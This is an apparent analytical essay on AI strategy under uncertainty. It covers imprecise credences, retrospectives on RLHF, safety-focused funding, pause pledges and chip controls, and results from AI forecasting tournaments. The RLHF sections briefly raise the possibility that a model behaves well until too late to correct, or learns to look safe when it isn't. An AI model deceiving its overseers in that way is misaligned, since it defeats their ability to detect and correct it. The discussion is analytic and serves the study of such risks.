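Resilience is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each give the next training programme for policy staff a 50% chance of success. The newcomer knows nothing about such programmes, while the veteran has seen about a hundred, half of which succeeded, so the veteran's credence is more resilient.

A Beta distribution can represent both states of mind. It spreads belief over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The probability that the next programme succeeds is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success a person observes adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*. The newcomer's distribution is Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate as equally plausible. The veteran's is Beta(50,50), which puts about 95% of her belief on rates between 40% and 60%.

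If both then see one programme succeed, the newcomer's probability that the next one will succeed rises to 2/3 (67%), and the veteran's to 51/101 (50.5%).

The newcomer and the veteran both said 50%, so they should bet the same way if they have to bet before seeing anything. The difference between them matters when they can wait. Say backing a programme gains 100 units if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, so the average gain at 50% is zero. Each can watch one other programme first, and will go ahead only if that one succeeds. After seeing a success, the newcomer would expect to gain 33 units by going ahead. The chance of seeing one is 50%, so watching is worth about 17 units to her. It is worth half a unit to the veteran.

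Lewis recommends giving a precise number and a note on its resilience. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and say she expects another five hours of work to move that figure by six points, up or down. She can check this later by doing the work and seeing how much her estimate changes. She can't coherently expect it to change in a particular direction, because if she expects to be at 20% on average after five hours, she should say 20% now. Alternatively, her note might give a range for what a panel of superforecasters would say, which is useful when nobody will ever learn the right answer.

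A credence can be resilient because it already rests on a lot of evidence, or because little new evidence is likely to appear. The veteran's credence is resilient for the first reason. A credence that a longer American lead would make advanced AI safer might barely move in a month of research, but only for the second reason. The note should therefore specify which evidence the credence is resilient to. Even the veteran would have to reconsider if she learned that her hundred programmes had trained a different kind of student.

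### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think that no single probability, however carefully qualified, is the right response to poor evidence. They instead represent belief by a set of probability functions, called an imprecise credence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines an imprecise credence as a set *P* of probability functions. Each function *p* gives every proposition a number from 0 to 1, with *p*(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of ways the world could be, and *p*(*X* or *Y*) = *p*(*X*) + *p*(*Y*) whenever *X* and *Y* cannot both be true. The credence in *X* is the set of all the values *p*(*X*) for *p* in *P*. The set *P* is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and update on new evidence in the standard way.

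Each member of *P* gives every option an expected value. Under the rule used here, option *A* is better than option *B* only if *A* has the higher expected value under every member of *P*.

Suppose a policy will gain or lose 100 units, and committee members' probabilities that it will help run from 40% to 70%. Its expected value then runs from −20 to +40, so it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two options aren't equally good either, because making the policy five units better whatever happens would shift the range to −15 to +45, and the policy still wouldn't be better than doing nothing. Every member would prefer the improved policy to the original even though the two ranges overlap, so the ranges alone don't contain everything the committee believes.

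A statement of "40% to 70%" can be misread, because it may express either an imprecise credence or the resilience of a precise one, meaning how far the person expects it to move with further work. Someone who says 55% and expects further work to leave her somewhere between 40% and 70% still acts on 55% today, whereas someone with an imprecise credence has no single number to act on.

### The case for sets

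The main argument for using sets of probabilities is that a single number can be arbitrary. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) opposes sets but gives an example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in the evidence seems to favour 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

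Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities can give different answers depending on how we describe them. Suppose we know only that the transition to advanced AI will take between one and ten years. If we treat every duration as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it takes longer than five and a half years. If we treat every speed as equally likely, where speed is one divided by the duration, the chance is 9%. We can instead state our uncertainty as a set of probabilities that includes both answers.

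People's choices also suggest that they distinguish known odds from unknown ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience doesn't explain these choices either, since a person who maximises expected value bets the same way on a 50% probability however resilient it is. People still disagree about whether the choices are rational or just a common mistake.

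Evidence can never narrow a set of probabilities that contains every value from 0 to 1. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a strategy works as if it doesn't will move a range of 20–80% to about 50–94%, but it leaves a range of 0–100% unchanged. Sets are also harder to score than single probabilities. The Brier score rewards people for reporting the credence they actually hold, but *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses an impossibility theorem to argue that no scoring rule can do the same for sets.

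### Elga's objection

Elga's own objection is that sets of probabilities can permit foolish sequences of choices. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that both are coming, you care only about the money, and your opinion about rain will not change in between. Refusing both bets is foolish because taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but a set of probabilities can permit you to refuse both.

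If you have a single probability for rain, you never refuse both bets, because Bet A is worth taking when that probability is below 60% and Bet B when it is above 40%. But if your credence is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Neither bet is better than refusing under every probability in that range, so you may refuse the first and then the second.

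Elga argues that if you care only about money, having refused Bet A gives you no reason to accept Bet B, because Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you Bet A. He also rejects betting as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%, because evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify betting that way.

Some defenders accept the test and say that a different rule, maximin, passes it. Maximin picks the option whose worst expected value across the set is highest. If you look ahead, you see that after refusing Bet A you would refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing, while after accepting Bet A you would accept Bet B and be sure of $5, so you accept both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that maximin avoids the double refusal in general, given some modest assumptions about what you know of your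 future self. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that this rule escapes his argument but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, an awkward result for a field that spends so much on research.

Chandler also shows that the "every member" rule fails even his milder version of the test. Its defenders must say that refusing both bets is acceptable or that the test is unfair. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who sees nothing irrational in refusing both bets. Even if every decision rule for sets had some flaw, the evidence about the stranger's bag would be no more precise.

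The dispute matters for AI strategy. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) uses imprecise values to argue that impartial altruists cannot rank any action above another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026) shares Elga's paper and endorses its conclusion.

In practice, a funder can often avoid Elga's trap. Suppose one grant would gain 15 units if China turns out to be willing to make a deal on AI and lose 10 if it doesn't, while another would lose 10 if China is willing and gain 15 if it isn't. A funder who considers them months apart might reject both. If she plans the year's grants together, she can compare funding both with funding neither. Funding both gains five units whether or not China is willing, so it is better under every probability in her set. Elga's bettor can't make this comparison because the bets arrive one at a time.

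### A model statement

A useful statement of a strategic conclusion combines several of these formats. The following example, with invented figures, shows how an analyst might report on the Match Act, the bill on allied sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

> Compared with leaving export rules as they are, I think the act has a 45% chance of lowering the risk of existential catastrophe, a 30% chance of raising it and a 25% chance of making no real difference. I expect it to cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points if it helps and add about 0.5 if it does harm, so my best estimate is a cut of 0.03 points. I have high confidence that the act would reduce sales of equipment to China. The evidence on whether a longer American lead makes AI safer is limited, and agreement is low. Another month of work would probably move about ten percentage points between the chance of benefit and the chance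 of harm, but I can't say in which direction. I would raise the chance of harm if Chinese officials broke off safety talks because of the bill, and the chance of benefit if American developers made binding commitments to spend part of their lead on safety testing.

If the month's work moved ten points towards benefit, her best estimate would become a cut of 0.12 points; if it moved them towards harm, an increase of 0.06. She should support the act if she has to decide today, but do the work first if the vote is several months away. A colleague who thought the evidence could not favour any one estimate between those two over another would not rank the act above or below the current rules.

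## What can be learned from strategies already tried

Most strategic arguments are weakest at the last step, from an intermediate goal to a safer arrival of advanced AI. We can look for evidence about this step in strategies already tried. Four have left enough of a public record to examine: training models from human feedback, funding companies that promise to be careful, promising to pause, and restricting China's access to chips. For each, we can ask what its supporters expected, whether they reached their intermediate goal, what would have happened without the strategy, and what is still unknown about its final effect.

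### Training models from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model until it gives answers that the second would rate highly.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, and explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He expected basic versions to have problems, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would learn more by building a basic version and studying how it failed than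 by arguing about it beforehand. They could then try harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone.

RLHF was a great success. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, DeepMind used it in Sparrow, a chatbot that helped lead to Gemini, and Anthropic used it in the predecessors of Claude. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks this success mostly served commercial AI. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that the harder methods never really arrived, and that the engineering work on RLHF looked much like the work someone would have done to make AI more capable.

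The estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI development are guesses, but they are unusually explicit. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano's essay appeared, estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of that to RLHF. He thought total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so the extra came to 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each dollar that followed ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of the money went directly toward general intelligence. If the effect grew in proportion, Christiano's one or two weeks would become three to ten. Christiano guessed that everything he had personally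 contributed at OpenAI sped up advanced AI by a few days.

They disagreed more about what would have happened anyway. Christiano believed that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training a model on examples of good dialogue. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

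A few comparisons suggest how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improved language models, but each has a weakness. In 2022, OpenAI offered one version of its language model trained on highly rated answers and a later version trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the later version was better by a real but modest amount, though the two may also have learned from different data. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which gave such erratic answers that he called it "economically unviable". He took this as a sign of what companies could sell without RLHF, but he relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times its size. As the researcher Beth Barnes told him, the smaller model had learned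 to please those same raters, so the result probably overstates the gain.

These comparisons help show how much RLHF improved a product in 2022, but they give little evidence of how soon someone else would have used it, which determines how much difference Christiano's team made. One reader argued that the work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. But getting RLHF two years early would give companies two more years to sell it as well as giving safety researchers two more years to study it. In a later reply, Christiano said the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later. If so, safety research gained less from the head start than he had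 hoped.

Nobody knows whether the acceleration was harmful overall. Christiano argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI progress, which leaves nothing to slow progress down later. But he doesn't claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust his reasoning about consequences on that scale. He is more confident that people who set out to advance safety faster than capability did the opposite.

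### Funding developers that promise safety

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

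Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI more than it had given in all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, namely the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. On this view, the grant could do harm even if OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

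Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, but it is hard to tell what difference he made there. One reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but notes that any board member's effect is hard to establish. Two years after Karnofsky left in 2021, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days. This suggests that board seats carried less power than they seemed to, at least by then.

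The same reply rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. Another participant agreed, but pointed out that critics of the grant don't need to believe that idea. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had less money, or accepted worse terms from another investor. Whether the grant did harm or good depends on which of these would have happened, and nobody outside the negotiations can easily tell.

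In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Its first investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In a 2025 exchange with a critic, Tallinn said the founders could have raised the same amount without him, perhaps on better terms. He believed they chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' interest in profit from shaping their early strategy. He acknowledged that having "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

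If Tallinn's money was replaceable, he deserves little blame for any harm Anthropic has done by competing and little credit for its safety research. His investment would then matter mainly for the endorsement it gave Anthropic and the profit it gave him. He had reservations about the endorsement at the time, and his critic noted that investing in a company can make it harder to criticise later. Tallinn described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. By the critic's figures, grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the routes he gives through, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Whether those grants count in favour of the investment depends on what they achieved, which is just as hard to judge.

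It is even harder to judge whether the world is better with Anthropic in it. A reader of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (Ngo, 2026), an earlier post in Ngo's series, defended the company by arguing that it had done more good alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and would probably support efforts to pause. Ngo's complaint is partly about the baseline. Dario Amodei led the scaling-up of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Ngo thinks this helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must run responsibly. We can treat that race as given if we start the comparison in 2021, but starting in 2017 means asking whether the same people could have avoided it.

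In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic had already defended itself in September, after a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused it of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Both sides could be right, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still increase the total risk by making them hurry.

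Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. We can learn from his remarks how much work remains, but not whether less would remain if Anthropic had never existed. The 2026 essay *Have we already lost?* counts the safety community's reliance on Anthropic as a loss of independence, but describes the company's improved chances of gaining and keeping a lead as encouraging.

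### Promising to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which committed the company to stop developing more powerful models for as long as its safeguards did not keep up with the risks. Supporters hoped that the company would still follow a rule written in advance when a lot of money was at stake, that competitors would copy the rule, and that governments would eventually make it law.

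Part of this happened. Other developers published similar frameworks, and California now requires the largest ones to do so. The policy also seems to have affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025, for example, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. We can't tell whether it would have taken the same precautions without a written policy.

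In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) attributes this to competition and the lack of federal regulation. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued.

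That argument may well be correct, but it was available in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A unilateral promise to pause is useful mainly because it applies even when rivals keep going. Critics can therefore treat its withdrawal as evidence about how likely developers are to keep other such promises. The lack of federal regulation is a better reason to withdraw the promise. Someone who expected governments to impose binding rules on every developer within a few years could sensibly have made the promise in 2023 and withdrawn it once such rules looked unlikely.

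Other companies have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a general retreat by AI companies, including several that once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it. The report it covers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". The organisers of the November statement also cite Anthropic's decision.

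We don't know whether the old policy would ever have required Anthropic to pause, or whether Anthropic would have complied. The policy's overall effect is unclear even for the years it was in force. It may have improved the company's preparation and provided a model for legislation, but it may also have reassured officials who would otherwise have pushed for binding rules sooner.

### Restricting chips

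The Americans who designed the 2022 chip controls expected them to slow Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. Four years later, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, and Chinese companies complain of a shortage of chips. Both facts are consistent with the controls having worked, but the United States was already ahead when they began.

DeepSeek's success, which led Mallaby to doubt the controls, is weaker evidence against them than it first seemed. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model behind its breakthrough on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The United States did not ban their sale to China until October 2023. So the model shows that the first version of the controls was too loose, or that good engineers can do a lot with a limited supply.

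Smuggling and the use of foreign data centres make the results harder to interpret, because they let Chinese companies get around the controls. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The results from 2022 to 2026 are therefore only a rough guide to how tighter controls will perform.

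The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. If those suppliers catch up sooner as a result, the United States will have permanently lost leverage in return for a temporary advantage. But the Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so some of this substitution would have happened anyway. To measure how much the controls added, we would need to know how fast Huawei would have grown if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia.

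The US government changed its export rules for Nvidia's chips more than once in 2025, which makes it possible to compare periods with tighter and looser rules. But companies can stockpile chips when they expect a ban, and a model released today may depend on chips bought a year or two earlier, so an effect that appears under one policy may be due to the previous one.

The November rule may allow a better test, because it should hurt Chinese developers that rely on foreign data centres more than those that don't. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign access entirely. If Moonshot slows down and comparable companies with their own chips do not, that would be good evidence that the rule achieved its immediate aim, though it wouldn't show whether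 slower Chinese progress makes catastrophe less likely.

### Why hindsight settles so little

We see only one history, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a strategy that changes the odds by a few percentage points. Suppose someone thinks a past strategy is equally likely to have lowered or raised the risk of a catastrophe in the next decade. She puts the chance of avoiding one at 90% if the strategy lowered the risk and 85% if it raised it. After a safe decade, her credence that the strategy helped should rise from 50% to only about 51%. After a catastrophe, it should fall to 40%.

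A medical trial compares hundreds of people who receive a treatment with hundreds who don't. AI strategy has no such control group, and one company makes a poor control for another because they affect each other. Suppose two companies have 50 safety researchers each, and a new company hires 30 from each of them. It would have 60, and they would have 20 apiece. Comparing the three companies would make the new one's arrival look like a gain for safety, even though the total number of safety researchers hadn't changed.

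A strategy's most important effects may also come last. If RLHF is a necessary step towards aligning superintelligence, Christiano's early work could be valuable long after its commercial effects have faded. But RLHF could also teach models to look safe when they aren't, and the harm from that may not show until models are powerful enough for it to matter.

Retrospectives also tend to miss restraint, because a history assembled from papers and products will include few people who could have sped up AI but chose not to. A member of ACS, a small research group, told Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models better at acting as agents and had decided not to publish them. The group then struggled to raise money and keep its staff. Had it published, it would probably be better known and feature more in assessments of the field today.

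Most people with detailed knowledge of these cases have a stake in them. Christiano was assessing his own research, and Tallinn his own investment. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its 2017 grant page that Karnofsky shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. Critics have stakes too, since someone who has left a company has reason to believe that leaving was right. Ngo admits that he once voted down a post criticising the safety community's silence about AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and that his desire for prestige was a large part of why he joined it.

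Even basic facts are in dispute. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* counts Christiano among those who supported the aggressive scaling that set off the AI race, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. After readers showed him new evidence, Ngo withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. If people who worked in the same building remember events differently, outsiders should be cautious about explanations that depend on what someone intended or opposed.

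In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser listed AI governance work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome. He added in a footnote that each piece of work had presumably improved them only very slightly, and that some doubt usually remained about whether it had done good or harm.

### Partial tests

Narrower questions, such as whether a company keeps its promises, are easier to answer. The Future of Life Institute's index gives funders some evidence on this by comparing what companies publish about safety with some of what they do. The institute rates Meta's written policy on whistleblowing as reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company. However, the institute campaigns on AI risk, and its choice of measures is open to challenge. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the index penalises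 companies that release their models for others to modify, because those companies let customers add the controls they need.

Intermediate measures such as these are useful only if they track the outcome people care about. *Our work is low skill expression*, an essay on AI policy work, uses the Vietnam War as a warning. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in brilliant young analysts who managed the war by what they could count, including casualties, flights and kill ratios. They reasoned carefully, but the result was a catastrophe. The same could happen in AI policy if people count bills passed, researchers trained or frameworks published without checking whether any of them makes an accident less likely. A measure deserves more trust when it is closely tied to the harm. For instance, testing whether a safeguard stops trained attackers is more informative than checking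 whether a company has a document describing the safeguard.

Dated predictions provide another test, because their authors can't quietly revise them. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version of his feedback method in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a harder one by the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A similar plan today should allow more time for delays, though these delays don't show that the research was a mistake.

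Ngo proposes something similar for strategic decisions. He wants people to state the cruxes of a decision, the beliefs that would change it if they proved false, and then either admit when events disprove one or say publicly that their reasons have changed. Under that rule, an early investor in Anthropic might have written in 2021 that the investment depended on the company not pushing the frontier of AI capability. Others could check that belief without knowing what would have happened without the investment, and the investor could not go on supporting the company for some other reason without saying so.

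### Poor concepts or chaotic politics

Ngo thinks that better concepts could remove much of the uncertainty about whether a strategy helps or harms. In an online exchange about the purpose of strategy research, he complained that many people say they accept the idea that AI safety work sped up AI and turned the American government against AI safety, but almost nobody studies how to avoid repeating such mistakes. He argued that the most robust conclusions come from fields such as physics and statistics, whose concepts people have tested in many ways. Relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time but left most of the practical conclusions of Newton's mechanics intact. He said that strategists rely on terms such as "alignment" and "lock-in" that are too vague to support such robust conclusions.

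The other researcher guessed that the uncertainty came much more from how chaotic social and political events are, and that removing it might require simulating whole societies many times. Ngo replied that everything looks chaotic until someone understands it, as the movements of the planets did before Kepler, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The other researcher answered that some things really are chaotic, and that it is unclear how much of politics is.

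In the replies to his retrospective, Ngo argued for betting on better theories because someone who finds a subject messy can't easily tell whether the mess is in the subject or in their understanding of it, and people who blamed the subject have often been wrong. He conceded that some fields have remained messy. Theories are also harder to test in politics than in astronomy. Planets repeat their orbits, so astronomers could check Kepler's laws again and again, whereas a theory of how movements shape a new technology would have only a few loosely similar cases to go on.

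The four strategies provide evidence for both sides. Habryka says he had argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and Hoffman saw in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's grant would make OpenAI look more respectable. Those effects followed from how the technique and the deal worked, so more people could have foreseen them with more careful thought. Their size was harder to foresee. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and Habryka, who already thought its impact was large, raised his estimate by half. A better concept of leverage also would not have let anyone predict in April 2025 that the White House would reverse its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip by July.

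Some readers of the retrospective doubted that either explanation was needed. One suggested that AI's capabilities were much easier to advance than its safety, and that drawing attention to artificial general intelligence was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, perhaps no available strategy would have done much better, and it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates who declined to invest in Anthropic, blames the fact that humans in general are bad at strategy. He points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety group that Ngo treats more kindly, once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team.

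Ngo's opponent in the exchange agreed that someone might need far deeper concepts to be more than 90% sure that AI will end in disaster, but thought a much lower probability would justify action. His argument, like Chappell's, supports testing models and other low-risk measures, but it does not show whether the strategies examined here help or harm.

Forecasts could help settle the dispute. If poor concepts are the main problem, people who adopt better ones should begin to predict the side effects of new strategies more accurately than equally well-informed people who don't. If politics is the main problem, even much better concepts should help little in predicting anything that depends on elections, rivalries or a few leaders' decisions. The November chip rule would be a reasonable first test, because its effects on Chinese developers, Huawei's sales and talks between the two governments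 should begin to appear within a year or two.

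## How accurate forecasters of AI have been, and what changes their minds

The dates set for some AI forecasts have passed, so we can check how well people predict AI. Most of these forecasts are about how fast AI would improve, and hardly any are about what a strategy would do. Their main source is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers have since run several studies of why people disagree about AI and what would change their minds.

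### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The superforecasters who took part had proved accurate on questions up to about two years ahead. All 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute designed these four stages to encourage participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

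Because nobody could check in 2022 whether forecasts about 2100 were right, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would say. They are testing whether skill at predicting others' answers is an early sign that someone's long-range forecasts are reliable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

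Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question before they came. Others blamed the written comment threads or loyalty to their teams.

The gap between the groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that community. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks.

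The form of the question can also greatly affect the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that this affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even so, estimates such as 0.38% or 3% are not precise measurements.

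### What the scoring showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared what AI systems had achieved on four tests with the probabilities that each group had given to those results:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
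| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because faster general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. It is therefore fairer to say that each group made one large mistake about AI than four separate ones.

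The experts did worse on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

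However, individual forecasters were not more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours these rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

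A median works well because individual errors partly cancel out, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a similar pattern in about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Someone predicting sales of chipmaking equipment should therefore start from the trend and consult several people. When predicting what AI will be able to do, she should also allow for the possibility that they are all too cautious.

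### Accuracy and views about the long run

Forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-run risk, and this matters more for strategy than any of these scores. If two advisers disagree about whether slowing AI would make the world safer, the one with the better record deserves more trust about next year's test results, but the tournament gives us no reason to prefer her view of long-run risk.

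One explanation for the missing correlation is that participants differed too little in skill for a link between skill and opinion to be easily detected. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. Another explanation is that the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, so events by 2025 would reveal little about which group is right about 2100.

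The tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have generally better judgement, or they may just know more about what forecasters think. We can't tell which until more of the tournament's questions resolve.

### Eight weeks of argument

If slow replies and anonymous teams kept people from changing their minds, a smaller and more intensive exchange should change more minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about it, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded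 the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's case well.

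Despite these differences, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

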